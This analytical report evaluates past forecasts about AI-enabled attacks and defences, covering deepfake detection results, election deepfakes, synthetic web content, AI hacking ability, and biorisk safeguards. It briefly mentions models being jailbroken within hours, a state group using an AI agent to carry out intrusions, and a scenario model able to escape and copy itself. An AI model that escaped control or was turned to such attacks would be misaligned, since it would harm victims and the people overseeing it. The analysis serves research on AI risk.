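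False alarms add up with every extra check, as they do with separate watermark detectors. The argument that a defender needs to find only one mistake in a fake leaves this out. Twenty independent checks, each with a false positive rate of 1%, would together flag about 18% of genuine videos.

### The 2020 Deepfake Detection Challenge

The first large test came shortly before Gartner's deadline. Facebook, with Microsoft, Amazon and several universities, offered $1 million in prizes for the best detectors. It paid actors to appear in the videos and released more than 100,000 ten-second clips for training, most of them face swaps. More than 2,000 teams entered. The organisers chose the winners by testing the detectors on 10,000 videos that no entrant had seen, half of them from the internet.

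Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports 82.56% accuracy for the best model on the public test set and 65.18% for the winner on the unseen videos. The winner had ranked fourth on the public set. No entrant reached 70% on the unseen videos.

It is unclear what the 65.18% measures, because the Deepfake Detection Challenge website calls it "average precision", a different statistic. The contest was decided on a clearer measure, log loss. Entrants gave each video a probability of being fake and were penalised by the negative logarithm of the probability they had given to the right answer. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.693. The winner scored 0.198 on videos that Facebook had made but 0.661 on videos from the internet, only just better than answering 50% every time. About 40% of all submissions did worse than 0.693 on the full test.

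The best models could still partly separate real internet videos from fake ones, with an AUROC of 0.734. But when the winning model was set to catch 90% of the internet deepfakes, only 54% of its flags were correct. If half of those videos were fake, it would have flagged about 77% of the genuine ones. Dolhansky and colleagues point out that on a real platform, fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake, so nearly all of a detector's flags would be false alarms.

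Models that did well on the public set also tended to do well on the unseen videos. According to *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes* (Kahn, 2020), Facebook's researchers took this as a sign that the same techniques would work in the real world, even on fakes made with new methods. They also called that kind of generalisation an open problem.

### Real-world fakes from 2024

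Published detectors performed badly in a test on deepfakes from 2024. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected videos, audio and images that people had flagged as suspicious on social media or submitted to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. They ran nine well-known open-source detectors on this material and on the datasets from the detectors' original papers. They also retrained these detectors on 60% of the new material and tested 22 commercial models.

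| | Average AUROC, original datasets | Average AUROC, 2024 material | Best accuracy after retraining | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 69% | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues report that the AUROC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though their detailed results imply about 41% for video. These percentages understate the loss, because a detector that guesses already scores 0.5. The detectors lost about nine tenths of their advantage over guessing on video and images, and nearly all of it on audio.

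Newer generators account for only part of the fall. People usually submitted a recording because they couldn't tell whether it was real, so both the fakes and the genuine items were harder to classify than average. Retraining helped the audio detectors a lot, but the best retrained image detector scored 69%, barely more than the 63% scored by one that called every image fake.

The result for commercial audio detectors is probably too high. When the researchers couldn't trace a recording to a trustworthy source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible flaws and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it, which gave those detectors an advantage in the test. Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts would score at least 90%, because their labellers disagreed less than 10% of the time. But the labellers could search for the original recording and read fact-checkers' reports,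 while a detector had only the file.

These results don't support Corvey's optimism in August 2024, at least for tools on the market. Companies took part with their latest models from December 2024, and the best model got more than a fifth of the videos wrong. The study didn't include DARPA's own tools.

### Video generators in 2025 and 2026

Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors on 2,420 clips from seven current generators, each showing one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The detectors had all been trained on the 2019 face manipulations. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on a benchmark of face swaps and animated faces, but only from 0.44 to 0.70 on the new clips.

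The researchers then retrained the best detector on only 71 official statements and HunyuanVideo's imitations of them. They tested it on other kinds of clip, mostly from generators it had not been trained on. In a separate experiment, about 118 people watched five-second clips without sound and said whether each was real.

| Generator | Fakes that people spotted | Detector's AUROC, 2019 training | Detector's AUROC, retrained |
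|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2% | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Kling 3.0 | 58.5% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| LTX 2.3, starting from a real frame | 25.2% | 0.87 | 0.67 |

After retraining, the detector recognised fakes from three of the four commercial generators very well. But retraining on a different generator, Wan 2.2, hardly changed the average score, and retraining on LTX 2.3 lowered it. A company that updates its detector can't yet be sure which examples will help.

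Shykula and colleagues report that people spotted 52.6% of all the fakes, and call this barely above chance. That understates how well the participants did, because they wrongly called only 24% of the real clips fake. Someone who guessed "fake" at random 24% of the time would have caught only about 24% of the fakes. The participants' accuracy on real clips and on fakes averaged about 64%, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

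For LTX 2.3, however, people did no better than guessing. When the model generated clips from a real frame, people called 25.2% of them fake, almost the same rate as for real footage. With only 107 answers, the true figure could be about eight points higher or lower. Three of the older detectors scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on the same clips, so they contained traces that people couldn't see.

Other studies of human viewers got widely different results, probably because they used different fakes. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), viewers scored an AUROC of 0.93, better than the automated detectors. They caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the clips they flagged were fake. In *SynthForensics* (2026), viewers flagged only 31% to 45% of new synthetic clips of people.

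Averages like these also understate the danger from someone who publishes only their most convincing fakes. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports that 633 of 16,038 generated videos, about 4%, fooled all five people who judged them. At that rate, someone who made 25 clips could expect about one to fool five reviewers. Current detectors also had trouble with those 633 videos.

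The best model in *RobustSora* (2025), a benchmark that includes OpenAI's Sora 2, was right 82.4% of the time. Several specialised detectors scored lower, though they had typically reached 90% or more in their original tests. Evading a detector may not require a new generator. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark from the identity-checking company Sumsub in which simple changes to file quality defeated most open-source detectors.

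### Fake voices

Voice detectors have performed better than video detectors. Müller and Choong (*Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, 2026) repeated a 2021 online game in which people listen to a recording and decide whether it is real. The new version had 1,768 players and fakes from 138 voice systems, up from 472 and 13. A detector judged the same recordings.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake recordings that people recognised | 72.9% | 71.2% |
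| Genuine recordings that people recognised | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Detector's overall accuracy | 95.5% | 94.5% |

Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing signs of a fake but have become more suspicious of genuine speech. Suspicion alone can't explain the figures, because more suspicious listeners should also have caught more fakes. In 2021, people called fakes "fake" about 46 percentage points more often than they called genuine recordings "fake". By 2026 the gap was 35 points, so they had also become worse at telling the two apart, most likely because the fakes were better. Players recognised only 61% of fakes from commercial voice services.

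The detector's accuracy fell to about 84% on voices from systems built like language models, a common recent design. A test by outsiders would be more convincing, because the detector was an in-house model trained partly on private data and one of the two researchers also works for Resemble AI, which sells voice generation. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper that promotes one company's detector, cites an October 2026 ranking by the company Podonos in which 13 systems scored above 95%. But high scores on one benchmark may not last. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) warns that the main academic audio benchmarks contain no fakes from the latest designs of 2024 and 2025.

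Müller and Choong also cite a 2024 review of 56 studies with 86,155 participants, which found that people were right 55.5% of the time across all kinds of media and 62% of the time for audio. The players of the listening game did well by comparison, perhaps because they learned the right answer after every round and improved with practice.

### Did fakes outpace detection?

The answer to Gartner's 2017 prediction depends on what "outpace" means:

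| Meaning | By the end of 2020 | By the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New fakes defeat detectors trained on older ones | Mostly true | Mostly true for video |
| Detectors can't catch up after retraining | Not shown | False for several leading generators |
| People can't tell fakes from real recordings | False for the fakes that researchers tested | True for short, silent clips from at least one generator |
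| People trust genuine recordings less | Little evidence | True for voices |

If "outpace" means that new fakes get past existing detectors, Gartner was right, including about the timing. The winner of the 2020 challenge did only slightly better on internet videos than answering 50% every time, and published detectors have since failed on newer fakes too. But this was an easy prediction, since Gartner believed in 2017 that detection was already behind. If "outpace" means that fakes keep extending their lead, Gartner underestimated detectors, because a detector retrained on fewer than a hundred fake clips could score close to full marks on several of the newest generators. The tests provide little evidence of how quickly companies retrain the detectors they sell, which determines how long each new generator has an advantage.

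Li's forecast is easier to score. His shorter timeline ended in September 2020 and his longer one in September 2022. The participants in Shykula and colleagues' study also saw some face swaps from a dataset published in 2020. They called 48% of these fake, compared with 24% of the real clips in the same dataset, so they could still tell the fakes from real footage to some extent. The earliest clips in the study that people couldn't tell from real footage at all came from LTX 2.3, released in March 2026, five and a half years after Li's shorter deadline and three and a half after his longer one. Equally convincing fakes may have existed earlier without being tested this way, so the true error could be smaller.

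Li has also been wrong about algorithms so far. Several detectors could partly identify the LTX clips that people couldn't, even though they had trained only on much older face manipulations. If he replied that a video with detectable traces isn't perfect, his claim would be true by definition.

### Identity checks and live calls

Banks and other companies often check a new customer's identity by filming their face and comparing it with the photo on an official document. Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2026, deepfake attacks would lead 30% of enterprises to stop considering such checks reliable in isolation. Only a survey of enterprises could test this prediction, and it would have to establish whether deepfakes were the reason. Gartner named no such survey. It also gave no figure for 2024, which is a serious problem because careful security teams combine several checks anyway, and 30% of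 enterprises might already have considered face checks unreliable in isolation when Gartner made the prediction.

Gartner's later overview, *Deepfake Detection Market*, predicts that enterprises will spend more than $25 billion on authenticating digital content in 2030, but it doesn't estimate how many have lost confidence in face checks. The 2024 prediction therefore still has no score, though its deadline has arrived.

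Detection should work better when a company controls the camera or the call, because the company receives the video before a social network has compressed it, can ask the person to do something unexpected, and can check the device as well as the face. It may also know what the real person looks and sounds like. DARPA used this kind of knowledge when it modelled how prominent people move their heads and faces, according to GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*. *ExposeAnyone* (2026) describes a similar detector, which learns one person's expressions from genuine footage. It reached an average AUROC of 0.94 on Sora 2 videos of three well-known people, where earlier detectors failed. Gartner's overview calls detectors built for one channel, such as remote job interviews, "highly effective", though it gives no error rates and warns that attackers may get around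 a tool that checks only sound or only images.

But a company that runs an identity check rarely controls the customer's phone. Its software may be able to tell a live face from a mask or a screen held up to the camera, but some attackers bypass the camera and feed fake video directly into the software. Gartner reported in 2024 that these injection attacks had risen by 200% in 2023, and that existing standards for testing face checks didn't cover them. The increase doesn't show how many attacks succeeded, and attacks through the camera were still more common.

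Deepfakes are even harder to detect during calls. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake. According to *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026), phone calls are difficult to protect because phone networks compress the sound, remove some frequencies and lose fragments, which can distort the traces that detectors rely on. A useful detector must also raise the alarm within seconds, while the victim is still talking.

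Raza classified 438 research papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025 and found none that was mainly about live or streaming fakes. The true number is above zero. Raza's search covered security conferences poorly, and Chandra and colleagues cite a 2023 method that tests callers by setting them challenges during a video call. Researchers have still done far more work on recorded videos of public figures, the subject of 276 of the papers. Forecasts that detection will work on live calls therefore rest on much less evidence than forecasts about recorded video.

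## Forecasts of the attacks: election deepfakes, synthetic content, hacking and biological weapons

Forecasts of attacks help show whether people expect too much of defences in particular. Someone who overestimates how quickly AI technology in general will arrive will predict both attacks and defences too early, while someone with too much faith in defences will predict that attacks will come later or do less damage than they actually do.

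An attack forecast can be about capability or harm. The capability exists once somebody could use AI to make a convincing fake, break into a computer or build a weapon. Harm also requires an attacker who wants to do this, finds AI more useful than older methods and gets past the defences. Many warnings cite evidence of capability as if it were a forecast of harm.

### The 2018 wager

In June 2018 Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet a Manhattan cocktail that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. According to Political Wire, quoting WIRED, the video had to show someone doing or saying something they hadn't and get more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it.

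Crootof almost certainly lost. Metaculus' *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate* used the same threshold of 2 million views, but covered only American candidates, and resolved "no". InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* found no credible evidence that deepfakes had affected the 2018 midterms. Neither source covers elections outside the US, but a fake that fooled 2 million people would probably have made international news.

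The technology already existed. A 2018 demonstration showed Barack Obama saying words he never spoke. But the bet also required an attacker, a large audience and slow fact-checkers, and no serious attacker appeared, at least in the United States. The 81 people who answered the Metaculus question gave "yes" a 20% chance, for a good Brier score of 0.04.

Tim Hwang, who directed a Harvard-MIT initiative on AI ethics, explained the absence of deepfakes in Undark's *How Worried Should We Be About Deepfakes* (2018). Propagandists, he argued, want to spread the most disinformation for the least money. A deepfake took data, computing power and expertise, while a false caption on a real photograph cost nothing. Hwang bet that deepfakes wouldn't play a significant part in the 2020 elections either.

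He correctly forecast that deepfakes would do little harm in 2020, though one of his supporting arguments was weak. He thought recent research showed great promise for detecting them outside the lab, but even the best detectors in Facebook's 2020 contest did poorly on videos from the internet. This did not undermine his forecast, which depended mainly on what attackers wanted.

### Warnings before the 2020 and 2024 elections

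At a congressional hearing in June 2019, the law professor Danielle Citron warned that deepfakes could tip an election. NPR (2020) reported in October that hardly any had appeared in that year's campaign. Hany Farid, who studies visual misinformation at Berkeley, said that simple video editing works, even though deepfakes are more powerful.

Paul Barrett of New York University had put deepfakes first in a list of disinformation predictions for 2020. After the election, he suggested that the warnings might have deterred people from making deepfakes. That is possible, but the same argument could be used to excuse any failed warning, and Farid's explanation works without it.

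By 2024, making a fake was far easier. That January, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The New Orleans magician who made the recording said it had taken 20 minutes and cost $1.

The warnings grew as the capability improved. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni expected a "tsunami of misinformation" and said he was "completely terrified", according to IBTimes UK's *Deepfakes Could Fuel 'Tsunami of Misinformation' In 2024 US Election*. *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn* (Hetzner, 2024) quoted the political strategist Julius van de Laar, who thought the result would depend on a few votes in a few counties and that "AI might just make the difference". Etzioni added that he hoped to be wrong, and van de Laar said only "might", so neither made a forecast that can be scored precisely.

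Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, concluded that the expected surge of AI-generated misinformation never came. False claims about mail-in ballots and voting machines spread widely, but mostly as text, out-of-context pictures and conventionally edited video. Russian operatives hired an actress to accuse Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. Barrett, commenting on his second quiet election, said that generative AI had not been needed to mislead voters.

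Defenders may deserve some credit. OpenAI and Meta said their tools had blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of candidates. The consultant behind the fake Biden call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the tactic on that scale. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, who helps run a database of political deepfakes, thought detection, public warnings and bans had all mattered.

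These measures probably explain part of the shortage of deepfakes, but they are a poor explanation for the lack of influence. Anyone whose request was blocked by an image generator could still edit a real video, and many people did. If deepfakes had been much more persuasive than ordinary fakes, attackers would have had more reason to look for a generator with fewer restrictions.

AI also did some harm by making it easier for politicians to dismiss real evidence as fake, which the best-known warnings largely left out. Donald Trump said that a real crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated, and Mark Robinson, a candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported on his posts on a pornography forum. A politician can use this excuse whether or not anyone has made a deepfake of them.

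### Forecasts with probabilities

Forecasting sites asked narrower questions, which give a more mixed picture:

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deepfake of a US candidate gets 2 million views in 2018 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A damaging deepfake makes a major front page in 2023 | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| A politician in a G20 country blames an election loss on a deepfake before 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
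| A major deepfake scandal hits the 2024 US campaign | 26% while trading was open | Not stated | 0.07 if no, 0.55 if yes |

The 1% in the third row is misleading because it is the final forecast for Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023), when little time was left for a "yes". The question was open for 19 months. Metaculus also scores its users' combined forecast over a question's whole life, on a logarithmic scale where answering 50% throughout earns zero. The score here was −51.7, which implies that users typically gave "yes" a chance of about 65%, although the answer turned out to be "no".

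The same calculation gives an average of about 62% for Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022), close to its final 75%. Forecasters did better on this question, perhaps because any damaging incident, anywhere, was enough for a "yes". For a question about elections, the damage has to happen in that one area before a fixed date.

The market in the last row, Manifold's *Will there be a major deepfake scandal*, had three conditions. The deepfake had to be apparently intended to influence the election, it had to reach at least 100,000 voters, and mainstream media had to report that many people still believed it after a conclusive debunking. According to a commenter, the fake Biden call reached at most about 25,000 voters, which would be well short of the 100,000 required.

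A later listing, Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, shows the market as resolved, with "51%" beside it, but omits the answer. The percentage is probably the last price before the market closed, because the same page shows "55%" beside a market on whether Trump would win any state that Hillary Clinton won in 2016, and he did win one, Nevada. If so, traders had become less sure that there would be no scandal, although reviewers soon described the election as quiet for AI. The third condition may explain the doubt, because it leaves the creator to decide how many believers count as "many".

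Resolving Manifold's *AI voice synthesis will be used to fabricate dirt* also required judgement. For a "yes", one side in the presidential race had to present a fake recording as evidence against the other. Months after the election, someone proposed resolving it "no" by default and asked for counterexamples. The only one raised was the fake Biden call, which discouraged voting but didn't invent a scandal, and the market resolved "no".

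### Counts of deepfakes in 2024

Clegg (2024), in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, wrote that up to two billion people might vote that year. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case of political AI use that WIRED had recorded in those elections. Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no intent to deceive. In one of them, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to speak to voters.

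For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what a similar fake would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. The estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a News Literacy Project count that found seven conventional fakes about the US election for every one made with AI. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one.

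Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were judging their own forecast. They argued that getting people to see and believe a false claim is harder than making one. Partisans readily accept crude fakes that suit their views, and even a perfect fake rarely persuades anyone else. The figures fit this argument, but a list compiled by journalists will miss fakes that nobody noticed. The German Marshall Fund's list for the same elections, which starts in September 2023, has 133 entries.

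Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, found far more by counting individual social media posts. They started with 414 items from a deepfake database, fact-checkers and news alerts. They then removed those that were no longer online, fell outside May to December 2024 or failed other criteria, which left 231 deepfakes about the US election. Of these, 169 were still images and only 38 were videos.

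Almost two thirds of the 231 (149) appeared on six days in mid-August. Postiglione and colleagues connect such spikes with coming political events, and the Democratic convention was about to begin. Another possible cause is the image generator that Elon Musk's company xAI had just released, which had few restrictions on pictures of politicians. If that was the main cause, the number of fakes depended heavily on one company's safeguards.

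None of these counts measures harm. A joke image counts the same as a fake confession, and none of the studies estimates how many votes changed. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the 2024 elections. That suggests AI content was a small share of the problem, but the figure doesn't measure its effect on voters either.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

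Two years later, American campaigns were using AI openly and on a large scale. Franz and Ridout (2026) published *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* on 6 October. Ten days later, Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found more than 220 such ads, most of which didn't tell voters they used AI. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes the New York Times, which attributed more than 80% of the ads to Republican campaigns and their allies. Many of the ads showed an opponent next to a politician whom the intended audience dislikes.

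Forecasters had mostly worried about anonymous or foreign fakes, which detectors are built to expose. Here the sponsors were ordinary campaigns and political groups, which spent an average of roughly $600,000 per advertisement. AI makes the pictures cheap, so most of that money presumably paid for airtime. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that reaching an audience is the expensive part, but it also shows that a well-funded campaign can afford to reach one.

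Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, treats the advertisements as fulfilling earlier warnings. The warnings were right that such advertisements would be used, although it happened some years later than predicted. Ten days before the election, Dale Leal (2026) noted in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that nobody yet knew whether the advertisements changed votes.

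### The claim that 90% of online content would be synthetic

Another popular forecast was that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. People who repeat it usually cite Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol's 2022 report on deepfakes, *Facing Reality?*, attributed to "experts" an estimate that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026, and cited a 2020 book by the writer Nina Schick.

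The figure appears to have started with Victor Riparbelli, the head of Synthesia, a company that sells AI-generated video. He suggested to Schick that synthetic video might make up as much as 90% of all video within three to five years. Others who repeated the claim attributed it to "experts" rather than one businessman, extended it from video to all content, and often left out "as much as".

Measurements of web pages in 2025 were well below 90%. The marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles published between 2020 and May 2025. The AI-written share of new articles rose quickly after ChatGPT's release but levelled off at around half. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, examined 900,000 new pages from April 2025. About 74% contained some AI-generated text, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-generated.

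The share of pages that count as synthetic therefore ranges from 2.5% to 74%, depending on how much AI text a page must contain. Compared with Graphite's figure of about 50% for new articles, the forecast was about 40 points too high. The error is larger if "online content" includes the decades of older pages written by people. Both measurements predate the deadline by more than a year and depend on imperfect detectors. Neither covers video, the subject of Riparbelli's original guess.

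Even an accurate forecast of the volume of synthetic content would have been a poor guide to harm. A product description written by a chatbot counts as synthetic even if it misleads no one, and a page that nobody visits counts as much as a popular one.

### Hacking

Forecasters have done better on AI hacking, where tests can measure capability directly. The most detailed forecast is in Dean's (2025) *Security Forecast*. It supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses human researchers by the end of 2027. Dean predicted how the best model inside the leading American company would score on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions. The model gets ten attempts at each problem and must not cost more than human experts would.

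Dean also forecast a "hacking horizon". A model with a five-hour horizon can solve half of the hacking tasks that take a top five-person team five hours.

| | Dec 2024 (estimate) | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench score | 40% | 80% | 100% | – | – |
| Hacking horizon | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |

The five-hour figure comes from the hardest Cybench problem, which took the fastest human team 25 hours. Competition problems always have a solution, while a real hacker may have to try about five approaches before one works, so Dean divided 25 by five. After 2026, Cybench can no longer guide the forecast, which instead follows the scenario's assumptions about how much AI will speed up AI research, so the 40,000-fold rise during 2027 depends almost entirely on the rest of the scenario.

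The first Cybench forecast was close. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that its public model Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the problems it tried, with ten attempts at each. Dean had predicted 80% for December and expected companies' internal models to be ahead of their public ones, so his forecast may have been about right or slightly too low.

The forecasters who wrote the scenario reviewed their 2025 predictions in early 2026 and found that measurable AI progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged that AI was already very good at helping people hack, but were unsure how well it could hack alone.

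In April 2026 Anthropic answered much of that question with Claude Mythos Preview. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that the model had independently discovered thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic said the ability was a by-product of general improvements in coding and reasoning.

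FutureSearch's forecasters, who had helped with the original timelines and had thought the scenario far-fetched, now pointed out that Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public nine months before the scenario's leading company withholds its own model, in January 2027. The two models are only loosely comparable, because the fictional one might also be able to escape and copy itself, and FutureSearch judged that Mythos had not reached that level. Still, the ability to find vulnerabilities seems to have arrived ahead of the scenario's schedule, while AI progress in general was behind it.

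Nobody has a good way to score the hacking horizon itself. Scoring it would require timing expert teams on a representative sample of real hacking tasks. Cybench is now too easy to substitute for that sample, because models solve most of its tasks.

### What defenders gained from the same tools

A program that finds vulnerabilities is as useful to software maintainers as to attackers. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws first. Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tested the model, estimated that competitors could catch up in six to eighteen months. On that estimate, the defenders' head start could end between October 2026 and October 2027.

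There was earlier evidence that AI could fix software flaws as well as find them. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't known about.

Finding a flaw helps defenders permanently if everyone installs the repair, since attackers can then no longer use it. But many organisations update their systems slowly, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. FutureSearch thinks it increasingly likely that AI hacking will outpace defenders. Dean tentatively expects both the United States and China to approach a "defense favoured limit" through 2028. Both could be right if attackers do better at first and defenders catch up as they repair the backlog of flaws. Neither forecast has a probability or resolution criteria.

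Harm is harder to track than capability because victims and attackers both have reasons to keep quiet, so public reports can't give a reliable total. They do confirm that real attackers use AI tools. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's programming agent against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them, with the AI carrying out most of the operation.

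Some of the forecasts Dean collected may have the same problem. At a workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 security specialists agreed that a government would most likely steal an advanced model's weights from an American company before 2030. A different group of ten gave the US government only a 47% chance of discovering a 2027 theft within a month. If no theft has come to light by 2030, one may still have taken place.

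### Biological weapons

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) asked for forecasts of an attack capability, the resulting harm and the effect of defences. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who had excellent forecasting records on other questions. The harm was a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

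The capability was a score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems that arise in virology laboratories. Participants estimated the yearly risk of such an epidemic if a language model matched a top team of human virologists on this test. They then estimated it again on the assumption that governments required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, and that AI developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks. The experts' median answers were:

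| Situation | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI reaches the threshold | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI reaches the threshold | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI reaches it and the safeguards are in place | 0.4% | 4% |

The ten-year figures assume that the yearly risk stays constant. The experts thought that AI would multiply the risk by five and that the safeguards would remove more than 90% of the increase.

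Most participants expected AI to reach the threshold after 2030. But testing with SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Their forecasts were at least five years too late, a much larger error than Dean's on hacking.

The threshold is only a test score. Causing an epidemic takes materials, equipment, skill and intent, and a model that answers difficult questions supplies only part of this. The experts allowed for these obstacles in their risk estimates, which is why they put the yearly risk at 1.5% and not far higher. Their error about the date doesn't show that this estimate was wrong.

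Their confidence in the safeguards also depends on capable models staying private and resisting jailbreaks, and these conditions have not been met. Some leading commercial models are still easy to break, and testers have needed only hours to break each leading downloadable one. If downloadable models pass the same threshold, the 0.4% forecast no longer applies, even if the experts were right about the safeguards.

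Nobody can score the risk forecasts yet. A few years without an epidemic of this kind are almost as likely if the yearly risk is 1.5% as if it is 0.3%. By the rule of three, ruling out a yearly risk of 1.5% would take 200 years without one. A single epidemic would be stronger evidence that the risk was high, but scientists would first have to agree that people had caused it, and then establish whether AI had helped.

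## Why forecasts about defences go wrong

Some errors in forecasts about AI defences are common in AI forecasts generally. Three studies of AI forecasts illustrate them.

The largest range of questions comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. AI systems did much better than participants expected on three language and mathematics tests, and reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes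 in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or events that were unlikely.

Prieto found no overall bias across the 69 resolved questions in the Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and these errors roughly cancelled out. A maximally uncertain guess would get a log score of zero, and higher scores are better. About 70% of the forecasts beat that guess, and the average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus.

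The third study is a survey in which 421 people, mostly readers of the newsletter AI Digest and its followers on X, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking problems) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
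| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters underestimated AI's hacking ability by 20 points, even though half of them expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high". OpenAI did raise it, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.49.

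People therefore tend to underestimate AI's measured abilities, and often overestimate how quickly society will respond to a technology or adopt it. Many errors about defences fit this pattern. Forecasters underestimated the detection of AI-written text, which is itself an AI ability, and overestimated the labelling of AI content, which depends on adoption. But the pattern doesn't explain why the Hypermind forecasters, who expected too little of AI on mathematics, expected too much of robust image classifiers, or why davidad expected too much of defences against jailbreaks.

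### One success is enough for an attacker

A defence that stops nearly every attack can still fail quickly if attackers can keep trying. If it stops each attempt with probability *s*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it survives *n* of them is *s*<sup>*n*</sup>:

| Share of attempts stopped | Survives 100 | Survives 1,000 | Survives 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically never |
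| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

To have even odds of stopping all of 1,000 attempts, a defence must have a 99.93% chance of stopping each one. A forecaster who sees a 99% success rate in a test and predicts that the defence will hold has probably skipped this calculation.

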